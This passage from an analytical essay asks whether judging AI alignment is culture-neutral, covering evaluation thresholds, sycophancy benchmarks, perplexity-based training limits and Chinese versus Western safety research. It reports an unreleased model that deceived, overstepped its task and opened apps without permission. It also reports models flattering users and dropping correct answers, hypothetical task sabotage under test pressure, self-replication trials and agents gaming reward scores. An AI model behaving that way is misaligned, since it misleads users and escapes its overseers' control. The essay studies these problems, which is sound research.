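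The formula assumes that a correct decision does no harm and that there are only two options. Suppose the developer could instead wait a month for a test that would reliably reveal serious misalignment, and that the delay would do a hundredth as much harm as permanently withholding a sound model. The second team's threshold for waiting would then be about 0.1%, so both teams would wait.

Nothing in the calculation ties the relative harm of false alarms and misses to culture. A start-up and a regulator on the same street may differ on it more than two regulators on different continents, partly because the start-up bears the losses from false alarms, while many of the misses harm other people. A team's culture may affect how it weighs these harms, but showing that it does would require separate evidence.

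### Leaving the decision to someone else

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought they should report how probable a hypothesis is, because one verdict can't suit every use people may make of it. This fits the formula above, in which p and the costs are separate inputs. An evaluator could report a risk of 4% and let each company or government apply its own threshold.

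Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 4% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 4%, and so still has to make a value judgment. He is right, but that judgment may no longer matter much. If the true figure could be anywhere from 3% to 5%, the two teams would still make the same decisions as before. The judgment matters when the range of reasonable estimates includes somebody's threshold.

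Isaac Levi answered in 1960 that scientists commit themselves to their profession's standards of inference and can apply them without making ethical judgments of their own. A common standard in statistics is to reject a hypothesis if results like those observed would occur less than 5% of the time if it were true. The profession may still have built values into its standards. Rudner quotes a textbook that lists three common levels, 5%, 1% and 0.3%, and states that none has a rigid theoretical justification. Particle physicists are far stricter and usually claim a discovery only if chance would produce so strong a signal at most about once in 3.5 million tries.

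Levi's reply is useful for the question of neutrality even if it only moves the value judgment to the choice of standard. Laboratories in Lagos and Oslo that adopt the same standard can still reach the same verdict on the same results. But alignment researchers have not agreed on how much evidence is needed to count a model as safe enough to release.

### Classifying the evidence

Heather Douglas argues in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that values enter well before anyone calculates a probability. Her main example is a 1978 study in which researchers gave rats one of three doses of the pollutant dioxin, or none, for two years and then examined slides of their livers. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups examined the same slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. Classing doubtful slides as healthy may make dioxin look too safe, while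 classing them as cancerous may cause needless regulation. One re-examination, funded by industry, was used to weaken water-quality standards in Maine.

Alignment researchers also have to classify borderline cases. Suppose that in 2,000 test conversations a model clearly deceives the user in 40 and does something borderline in another 60. The rate of deception is 2% if the testers leave out the borderline cases and 5% if they include them. A team that worries about missing deception has a reason to include them, so its values may affect the evidence as well as the threshold.

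Toxicologists have to make an assumption about how harm depends on dose. They may assume that a small enough dose is harmless, or that harm shrinks steadily towards zero as the dose does. Alignment tests raise a similar problem, because testers often put a model under far more pressure than users do. Suppose that pressure could be measured, and that a model sabotages its task in 20% of extreme scenarios, which involve a thousand times the pressure of ordinary use. If misconduct is proportional to pressure, the model will sabotage about 200 of every million ordinary tasks. If it misbehaves only above some level of pressure, it may sabotage none.

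Evaluators could publish the borderline conversations separately and report both extrapolations, which would be better than a single figure because readers could see how much each choice affects the result. Douglas replies to such proposals that estimating the uncertainty requires further judgments, and that sometimes nobody knows the error rate. Epidemiologists, for instance, rely on death certificates but don't know how often these are wrong about rare cancers. Her argument shows that value judgments are hard to eliminate, but not that they always matter enough to change a verdict.

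### Recent defences of value-free assessment

Several philosophers think Rudner's argument has been accepted too readily. Henschen (2021) argues in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* that later critics, including Douglas, failed to refute Jeffrey or Levi. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) argue in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?* that Rudner's argument shows little more than the familiar point that scientists can be wrong. A statistical threshold helps scientists decide whether the data show a real effect, but a scientific claim normally needs several other kinds of support. They also expect that further evidence will eventually resolve disputes about evidence but may not resolve disputes about social values.

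*Inductive Risks and Evidential Thresholds* (2025), a newer version of the paper, adds that people who use social values to set a threshold face the same charge of arbitrariness. They would have to explain, for example, why a miss should count as 99 times as bad as a false alarm and not 90. That is a fair challenge to anyone who claims to have found the right threshold, but people still need a threshold when a decision is due.

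Their case is strongest for research without a deadline. A laboratory that studies why models deceive people can leave the question open until the evidence is better. Uygun Tunç and Tunç point out that the studies in the dioxin dispute had too few animals to distinguish the rival models, and that larger samples would have cost more. But a company with a launch date has to act on the evidence it has, whether it launches or cancels.

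Another question is who should make the judgment. *A (Consequence-Oriented) critique of the argument from inductive risk* argues that people who want science to benefit society should not want individual scientists to weigh social consequences in their research. However, Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that scientists who advise policymakers cannot avoid value judgments, for practical reasons that include the form in which they must communicate. For example, an evaluator who can report risk only as "low", "medium" or "high" has to decide which describes a 4% risk of serious misalignment.

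### What a sycophancy test measures

All of this assumes that the test measures what its name suggests, which psychologists call construct validity. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Many were meant to measure concepts with vague or disputed definitions, such as reasoning or harmlessness, and only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. Better statistics would help with chance variation, but a precise score on a badly named test is still misleading.

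Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, shows how much can depend on the definition. In one test, from Mrinank Sharma and colleagues in 2023, a model answers a factual question and the user then objects, without giving a reason, that the answer seems wrong. An early Claude model wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions it had answered correctly. The capital of Australia is Canberra whoever asks, so people anywhere can count how often a model abandons the right answer. (They also need to challenge its wrong answers, because a model that never changed its mind would get a perfect score.)

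Even this test requires some interpretation. A model might apologize, grant that the user has a point, and then repeat that the capital is Canberra. Some judges would count the apology as giving in, while others would consider it ordinary courtesy. As with jailbreaks, judges agree more when asked a narrower question, in this case whether the final answer changed.

Personal advice is harder to score because there is often no correct answer. In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues addressed this with ELEPHANT, a test that counts, among other things, how often a model validates the user's feelings, gives advice indirectly, or accepts a questionable assumption in the question. On average, models protected the user's self-image 45 percentage points more often than human advisers did. The result depends partly on who the human advisers are. A model that gives indirect advice 60% of the time would score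 40 points above advisers who do so 20% of the time, but only 5 points above advisers who do so 55% of the time.

Research on people gives some reason to expect such differences. In 1996 Rod Bond and Peter Smith combined 133 experiments from 17 countries in which a participant judged the length of a line after other people all gave the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the group more often in collectivist countries than in individualist ones. Going along with the group was a mistake in every country, though people may disagree about whether sparing the group embarrassment excuses it. Norms also change. Rong Chen reported in 1993 that Chinese speakers in Xi'an rejected nearly all compliments, but when Chen and Dafu Yang repeated the study there less than two decades later, most people accepted them.

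These studies involved people, not chatbots, so they can't show how users in different countries would judge a model. To test this directly, researchers could show people from several countries the same replies to a user who has made a mistake, then ask whether each reply was rude and whether they could tell that the model disagreed. In Japan, "that may be a little difficult" is often a clear refusal. If Japanese readers understood the disagreement but American readers missed it, the same sentence would mislead only the Americans. Testers could then apply one standard in both countries, that the user should understand that they made a mistake, but the model would need different wording in each country to meet it.

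User approval is a poor measure of whether an alignment method has succeeded. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered people too much. Before the release, the update did well on standard tests and users in a trial liked it, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' doubts.

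### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI made the opposite decision about a later model, confirming on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond its assigned task without checking back for instructions. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, adds that the model accessed apps it had no permission to use.

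Much of the work of judging whether an alignment method has succeeded is measurement. Evaluators can use an activity log to check which apps a model opened and whether anyone had authorized it to open them. Testers who share a definition of deception can count the deceptive answers, although they may disagree about borderline ones. Whether the model should have asked the user before acting depends partly on what users want, since an assistant that asks for permission at every step is of little use to them.

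OpenAI decided that the observed levels were too high. "Didn't quite meet the bar" implies a comparison between a result and a standard, and a company with the same result and a lower standard could have launched the model. Gangwar reports that OpenAI expected the model to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. This makes a false alarm more harmful, because users lose a more useful product, but it also makes a miss more harmful, because an unsupervised model has more time to do damage before anyone notices.

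OpenAI also had to decide what to do inside the company with the model it was withholding from the public. Jain said OpenAI wanted development to be safe in both settings. The model might be about as likely to deceive someone in either setting, but the consequences would differ, so OpenAI could reasonably use a different threshold for each.

### Perplexity as a limit

Two months later, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers use perplexity as a shared measure for deciding when to hold back. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower figures are better. Its logarithm is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A log-perplexity of 0.7 means that the geometric average of these probabilities was about 50%.

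*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the core of the plan, in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a specific milestone.

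He also released OpenAI's own figures, which cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out data from OpenAI's codebase (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the old rate and less than eight months at the new one.

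Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on behalf of Anthropic with its own curve and an offer to collaborate. Kaplan calls the measure, also known as pretraining loss, an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. One reason is that it leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives Anthropic's figures for four OpenAI models, with a separate index of capability:

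| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 is more capable according to the index. According to oaoage, Kaplan also objects that developers can shift the figure by changing how they train the model or format the test, and that a limit would push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

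Davidmanheim raises a simpler problem of units. Models divide text into tokens differently, and Anthropic's use more tokens per word. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,200, but the first divides it into 1,300 tokens and the second into 1,800. Their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.67, so the second seems to have passed Pachocki's range while the first is far from it. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, and engineers could adopt that correction without discussing values.

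The loss on a given text is a measurement, and so is each score in a capability index, although someone has to choose the tests and how to combine them. Pachocki's expectation about 0.68 to 0.70 and Kaplan's about reinforcement learning are forecasts, which evidence could support or undermine. Whether to have a limit, where to set it, and how well developers must be able to monitor a model before they cross it are decisions. A limit that is too strict delays useful systems, and one that is too loose lets dangerous ones through, so developers who accept the same curve can still disagree about where to set the limit.

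Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less about this than the dispute over perplexity suggests, since both want several measures and want development to depend on human oversight. To compare perplexity, their companies would need to test models on the same text. Each company now tests on its own code, so only the slopes of the two curves are comparable. If the common text were mostly English, a model trained mainly on Chinese might predict it poorly and become very capable before it reached the limit. The companies would also have to keep the text secret, because a model that had trained on it would predict it too well.

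## Chinese and Western research agendas compared

Agreement between Chinese and Western researchers would be a better test of whether alignment problems are culture-neutral than agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic. Those two companies compete hard, but many of their researchers live in the same city and read the same papers. Chinese and Western researchers work under very different political systems, and their governments are rivals in AI. They have agreed on a good deal, but how strongly this supports neutrality depends on which questions they agreed about and whether they reached their answers separately.

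### Five dialogues and a shared agenda

In October 2023 four computer scientists started the International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings at which scientists draft and sign joint statements. The four were Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists five meetings so far:

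| Meeting | What the statement called for |
|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | Coordinated international action on safety research and regulation |
| Beijing, 2024 | Red lines against AI that copies or improves itself without approval, seeks power, helps to build weapons of mass destruction, carries out serious cyberattacks or deceives its makers |
| Venice, 2024 | Plans for emergencies, proof of safety from developers, and research on verification |
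| Shanghai, 2025 | Proof of safety, red lines that outsiders can verify, and research on systems that are safe by design |
| London, 2026 | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The later statements are more urgent. The Shanghai statement warned that some AI systems already show the ability and inclination to undermine their developers' controls. The London statement predicted that within a year, people with little technical skill would have some of a state's cyberattack capabilities.

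Most of this is agreement about dangers and about what governments and companies should do. The red lines are value judgments, but like the thin target discussed earlier, they require people to agree only on what nobody could accept. A Confucian and a libertarian can both oppose a machine that copies itself without permission, and the signatories did not have to discuss what a good machine would do.

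The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a better test of the technical claim, because it covers technical research and not policy. Five of the 14 members of its steering committee work at Chinese institutions. Its priorities include tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, methods for removing dangerous knowledge from models that anyone can download, and ways to check the AI systems that developers now use to supervise other AI. The Singapore AI Safety Institute describes "a high level of expert agreement" on such priorities across companies and countries.

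The agenda calls disagreement about how AI should behave unsolvable and recommends handling it as human institutions do, for instance by voting. It also warns against "pluralism washing", in which technical methods for serving many viewpoints distract people from deeper problems of bias and power. As a moderate defender of neutrality would have predicted, people from 13 countries agreed on how to find out whether a system does what somebody intended, and also agreed that research could not determine what they should intend.

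The agenda's shared priorities partly reflect which subjects rivals can safely discuss. The organizers ruled out policy in advance, and the drafters wanted points of broad consensus, so a topic that split the contributors was unlikely to survive several rounds of comments. The drafters also looked for "areas of mutual interest", where a company or country gives up little by sharing results. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that the risks and benefits of working with a rival vary from one area to another.

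### Shanghai's red lines

A laboratory's own tests are harder to dismiss as diplomacy. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that promotes AI safety, published a framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose models. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) lists seven areas in which the framework sets red lines and earlier warning lines: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research by AI, deception and scheming, self-replication, and collusion.

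This list is much the same as those in most Western companies' frameworks, and it also leaves out discrimination. It has no heading for political content, even though China's rules for chatbots put such content first. Chinese researchers evidently distinguish between a model that might escape control and one that might embarrass the government, and write about them in separate documents.

A technical report published with the framework tested 18 models. None crossed a red line, and none reached the warning line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most reached it for persuasion, and some reasoning models reached it for self-replication or deception. The testers could not rule out that most models had also reached the warning line for biological and chemical risks. These results are now old, and Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reports that the organization's own risk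 indices had risen severalfold by August 2026.

Concordia now scores 47 models on five kinds of risk. *Nathan Goes to China*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast whose host spent two weeks in the country in July 2026, compares Concordia's ranking with the work of FAR.AI, an American group that measures how hard models are to jailbreak. Both put OpenAI's and Anthropic's models ahead of Chinese ones. National bias is unlikely to explain Concordia's result, since the organization is based in Beijing and publishes its ranking in Chinese.

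This is good evidence that people in different political systems can reach the same verdict once they share a list of dangers, but no evidence that they would choose the same list. These models might rank differently if Concordia scored them on refusing to write about Taiwan, just as the chatbot looked secure under one policy and insecure under another.

### Counting papers

Researchers' publications are a more direct sign of their priorities than the statements they sign. Concordia AI keeps a database of Chinese papers on the safety of frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and AI for scientific research. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted about six papers a month for most of 2023 and nearly 15 a month over the following half-year. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives Concordia's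 later figures, about 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026. Shanghai AI Laboratory contributed to about one paper in ten.

The host of *Cognitive Revolution* guesses that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred such papers a month. China's output is therefore of the same order, or a few times smaller. But China publishes far more AI research overall. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) puts its share of the world's AI publications in 2025 at 35.9%, against 12.0% for the United States. If safety papers followed the same ratio, 57 Chinese papers would correspond to about 19 American ones, and even the lowest guess for the English-speaking countries is more than twice that. Chinese AI researchers thus seem to spend a smaller part of their effort on frontier safety.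 (The guess covers several countries and is one man's, so only the direction of the difference deserves much trust.)

Comparing topics is harder. In Concordia's 2024 report, alignment was the largest topic, robustness was well represented, and work on the interpretability of frontier models was scarce. Concordia adapted its headings from the American researcher Dan Hendrycks. Chinese papers will mostly seem to fit American categories when sorted this way, because a paper on a problem with no American name has to go under the nearest heading or be left out.

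The report also excluded papers on smaller models and gives this as one reason it found little interpretability research, since much of that work uses small models. Western interpretability researchers often use small models too, so the same rule would also reduce interpretability's share of Western papers. A fair comparison would apply one set of headings and one size limit to Chinese and Western papers, preferably with a Chinese and a Western team each drawing up the headings. The published counts are too coarse for that, and they don't show which topics, if any, Chinese researchers avoid.

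Earlier evidence did suggest a different emphasis. According to *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, which covers 2023, the country's AI safety standards mostly dealt with security and robustness, though its main standards body had begun to mention alignment. Observers also noticed that many Chinese safety researchers worked on robustness or interpretability and few on how to specify a system's goals. A sceptic can attribute this difference to politics. An engineer can certify an image classifier without taking a position on values, but specifying a chatbot's goals soon requires one, and the Party has official views on values.

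That may be part of the explanation, but robustness was also a large and respected field in computer vision before chatbots existed, and many Western researchers stayed in it for the same reason. The rise of alignment to first place by 2024 fits either explanation. The counting method may also partly explain the rise, since the database excludes small models, including many of the image classifiers used to study robustness.

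Funding and career incentives also affect what researchers study. In the West, small nonprofits with a wealthy donor began much of the work on AI takeover, and China has almost no such groups. Of the 28 leading Chinese teams in Concordia's latest count, 20 are at universities. EconoTimes quotes Nick Corvino, who writes that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money", and notes that a foreign nonprofit must register an office or work through a Chinese partner. A professor who answers to a department will probably choose less controversial topics than an independent researcher with a grant. One professor who had published a good deal on AI safety told the host of *Cognitive Revolution* that *AI 2027*, a widely read American takeover scenario, was "too political", and was curious to hear that Americans compare their estimates of the chance of doom over lunch. If he had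 the same grants and freedom to pursue unpopular ideas as independent researchers in the West, he might choose different topics without changing his values.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, so the usual phrase for "AI safety" covers protecting people from AI, protecting AI from attackers, and protecting the state. Concordia writes "safety/security" where it cannot tell which is meant. (German has the same difficulty with *Sicherheit*.)

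In a July 2025 article for the China Media Project, Alex Colville argued that this ambiguity has misled Western observers. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, saw the safety pledge that Chinese companies made in December 2024 as a sign of "a surprising consensus" among leading developers in both countries. Colville considers the chatbot standard that many of the signatories helped draft a better guide to what they meant. That standard includes political rules, so a company's promise to test its models for safety may mean testing them for political loyalty.

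Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cites research that found political requirements increasingly embedded in China's technical standards for generative AI.

Colville is right about the pledge, and the name of an institution is weak evidence for the same reason. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, calls itself China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, but only its work would show what it counts as safety. Colville's argument applies much less to documents that name particular dangers. "Self-replication" does not come to mean "subversion" in translation, and the Shanghai framework defines its red lines without relying on the word *anquan*. Colville thinks scientists and officials on both sides are right to talk about catastrophic risks, but he denies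 that such talks show a common idea of safe AI, and nothing in the five joint statements contradicts him.

### Models, services and the power to recall them

Some differences lie in what people think they are testing. *Cognitive Revolution* describes an American habit of asking what the worst person could do with a downloadable model, while Chinese regulation applies to the service a company builds around one. Suppose a model complies with 30 of 100 dangerous requests, and the company's filter blocks 27 of those 30 answers. Someone using the website gets 3 dangerous answers, and someone who runs the downloaded model without the filter gets 30. A regulator of services would correctly report a failure rate of 3%, and a critic of open models would correctly report 30%.

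The Chinese approach rests on an apparent belief among officials and researchers that the state could withdraw a dangerous model inside China by pressing cloud companies to remove it and tracing unregistered computers through their electricity use. No other government has that power, so a release that China might reverse at home would be permanent abroad. A government that expects to recall models has less reason to fund research on models that resist tampering, so a political system can change how much a technical problem matters. It does not change the problem's answer, because whether someone can retrain a downloaded model to design toxins does not depend on whether they are in Boston or Beijing.

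The two countries also differ in how much companies disclose. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports on a review of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. Only 31 models had published safety results specific to them, and only nine had them by the day of release. The companies may have run private tests. *Cognitive Revolution* suggests that the government is expected to set standards and that a company would be overstepping if it published its own. If so, the difference is about who has the right to judge success, and it could persist even if Chinese and American companies ran identical tests.

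### Chinese proposals for alignment

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4* records three broad surveys of alignment by Chinese groups in late 2023. The best known is *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey*, by Jiaming Ji and colleagues, most of them at Peking University. It defines alignment as making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values, and names four objectives: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. It divides the field into "forward" alignment, which trains systems, and "backward" alignment, which gathers evidence about the results and governs the systems accordingly. A student in Berkeley could use it as a textbook, which is less surprising given that it summarizes a mostly Western literature and has co-authors at Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon.

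*Redefining Superalignment*, a 2025 paper by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and his colleagues, departs further from the usual picture. Superalignment is OpenAI's term for aligning systems more capable than people, and its researchers had mostly asked how a weaker supervisor could control a stronger system. Zeng's group keeps human supervision and leaves final decisions to people, but also wants the system to develop self-reflection and empathy, so that it works out what people need and cares about their welfare without being told. People and AI would then adjust to each other over time, which the paper calls co-alignment.

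This changes what counts as success. Großmann worried that a system might alter the values by which people later judge it, whereas Zeng's group intends some of this change. If people become more accepting of machines after living with them for ten years, a tester with a fixed target may suspect manipulation, while one who believes in co-alignment may see healthy adjustment. To distinguish manipulation from healthy adjustment, the second tester must answer the old moral question of which ways of changing someone's mind are good and which are bad.

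Co-alignment need not stem from a Chinese preference for harmony over command. In 2024 Hua Shen and colleagues, a largely American team, had already proposed "bidirectional" alignment, in which people also adapt to AI. Zeng is also not typical of his colleagues. The host of *Cognitive Revolution* asked repeatedly whether anyone was working on a Confucian equivalent of Anthropic's constitution and found nobody. He came away thinking that Chinese safety researchers prefer clear rules and reliable compliance to a system with a character of its own. One professor told him, "We're all engineers," and said that theirs was probably the generation weakest in traditional philosophy in all of Chinese history.

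FLAMES, a benchmark from researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory, tests models for ordinary harmlessness and for traditional Chinese values such as harmony. In the original results, an American model, Claude, came first, although it passed less than two thirds of the time. Good behavior may carry over between cultures better than one might fear, or most of the test may have concerned harms that everyone recognizes. Separate scores for the harmony questions, judged by people from both countries, would help decide between these explanations.

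### Why agreement may prove little

The odds form of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, shows how much an agreement is worth:

odds of neutrality afterwards = odds before × P(agreement if neutral) / P(agreement if not neutral)

Suppose someone starts at even odds that alignment problems are culture-neutral, and thinks neutral problems would lead two communities to the same agenda with probability 0.9. If the communities had no contact and the problems were not neutral, they might still agree by luck with probability 0.1. Seeing them agree would then raise the odds of neutrality to 9 to 1, or 90%. If the communities share teachers, papers and conferences, they might agree with probability 0.8 even if the problems were not neutral. Seeing them agree would then raise the odds only to 9 to 8, or about 53%. The numbers are invented, but they show that the strength of agreement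 as evidence for neutrality depends heavily on how much contact the communities have had.

The International Dialogues, the Singapore Consensus and the Shanghai framework involve some of the same people. All four founders of the dialogues sit on the steering committee of the Consensus, whose first draft drew on the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs. Concordia's chief executive signed the Shanghai statement and sits on the Singapore committee, and its staff helped write both the Consensus and the Shanghai framework. Concordia also counts China's safety papers. None of this is improper, and a small field needs people who will do such work. But because of the overlap, the dialogues, the Consensus and the framework are not three separate pieces of evidence.

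Chinese researchers also draw on Western alignment work. Concordia organized China's first lecture series on alignment, with Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah among the speakers, and had English papers translated to advertise it. When Tsinghua launched an AI safety hub in July 2026, speakers named research centres in Berkeley and London as their models, and slides showed the logos of American and British groups as prior work. One large Chinese company runs an AI agent that reads American discussions of AI safety and reports on them every day. Little seems to flow the other way. The host of *Cognitive Revolution*, who attended the Tsinghua launch, could find no English-language coverage of it. Because influence runs mainly from the West to China, one would expect the younger Chinese field to resemble the Western one whether or not the problems were culture-neutral.

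Invitations add a further bias, because scientists who think AI takeover is absurd seldom spend three days drafting a statement about it. Views outside these meetings are different. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, describes how China's foreign ministry dismissed a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a coordinated slowdown as "fearmongering", while President Trump denounced efforts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy". On that question the two governments were closer to each other than either was to Amodei, which counts against the view that political culture predicts opinions about AI risk.

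If one research community copied its agenda from the other, their agreement is weaker evidence that alignment problems are culture-neutral, but the copying is not evidence against neutrality either. Japanese physicists learned their subject from European books and teachers in the nineteenth century, and that is no reason to think physics is specific to European culture. The case for neutrality therefore needs other evidence, such as whether the borrowed methods work.

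### Looking for independent discoveries

The Cold War provides a good example of independent convergence. In 1971 Stephen Cook, in Toronto, proved that a certain logical puzzle is at least as hard as every problem in a large class whose solutions are easy to check. Leonid Levin, in Moscow, reached essentially the same result without knowing of Cook's and published it in 1973. They used different examples and approached the question differently, so their agreement is strong evidence that they reached the result because of the subject matter itself.

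An equally clear case of independent discovery in alignment would need two teams with no common source, different vocabularies and dated records, and a result that neither could have guessed from general discussion. The podcast *Cognitive Revolution* reports one possible case. At an event around Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2026, a speaker described confining a model's dangerous abilities to particular "experts", components that a developer could remove before use. The American company AE Studio and Anthropic had just published a similar method, called GRAM. The podcast's notes call the Chinese work independent. It may be, but GRAM builds on a paper on "gradient routing" that had been public since October 2024, and the Chinese team has published nothing showing what it had read.

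Self-replication is better documented. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that a system running Meta's Llama made a working copy of itself in 5 of 10 trials, and one running Alibaba's Qwen did so in 9 of 10. They concluded that AI had crossed a red line. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute tested a longer chain of abilities, including obtaining computing power and passing identity checks, and concluded that models could do many of the steps but were not yet a credible threat. The two groups used different definitions of self-replication, since Fudan's systems only had to copy themselves on a machine they already occupied. Little disagreement remained once people separated the two definitions. The Singapore agenda, which has a Fudan contributor and a British one, treats such results as early evidence about component abilities, not as proof that systems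 can escape.

Borrowed methods are easier to find, but they test something different, which is whether a method works regardless of who uses it. Researchers at Peking University adapted OpenAI's method of training from human feedback by scoring helpfulness and harm separately, so that the model maximizes helpfulness while keeping harm below a limit. They tested this version, Safe RLHF, on a model that Stanford had built from one of Meta's. In the other direction, DeepSeek published GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computation, in 2024, and American groups including the Allen Institute for AI adopted it. Neither method needed any change for its new country. But the Peking team mostly used the same broad ideas of help and harm as its American predecessors, so its success shows that the method works in both countries, but not how well it would work for a very different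 target.

Failures may be the best place to look for independence, because a developer can run into one without having read about it. Alibaba's Qwen models developed emergent misalignment under much the same training as OpenAI's. In October 2026 Concordia's newsletter described how DeepSeek deals with reward hacking in its agents. DeepSeek's engineers had surely read about reward hacking, but reading about it does not cause it. They train their agents on automatic scores, as American companies do, and the agents learn to exploit flaws in the scoring. This supports the claim that failures recur regardless of who builds the system, at least among developers who make the same basic choices.

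Researchers could test whether country affects the choice of problems by recruiting control engineers, nurses and accountants in China and the United States who have never read about alignment. Each person would read the full logs of several AI agents that went wrong and write down, in their own language, what had failed, how serious it was and what they would investigate first. Judges who did not know the writers' nationality would then compare the answers. If the Chinese and American engineers' answers resembled each other more than either group's resembled the nurses', profession would matter more than country. If both groups of engineers noticed an agent cheating but only one thought it worth a research programme, they would differ in which problems they choose to study rather than in which failures they see.
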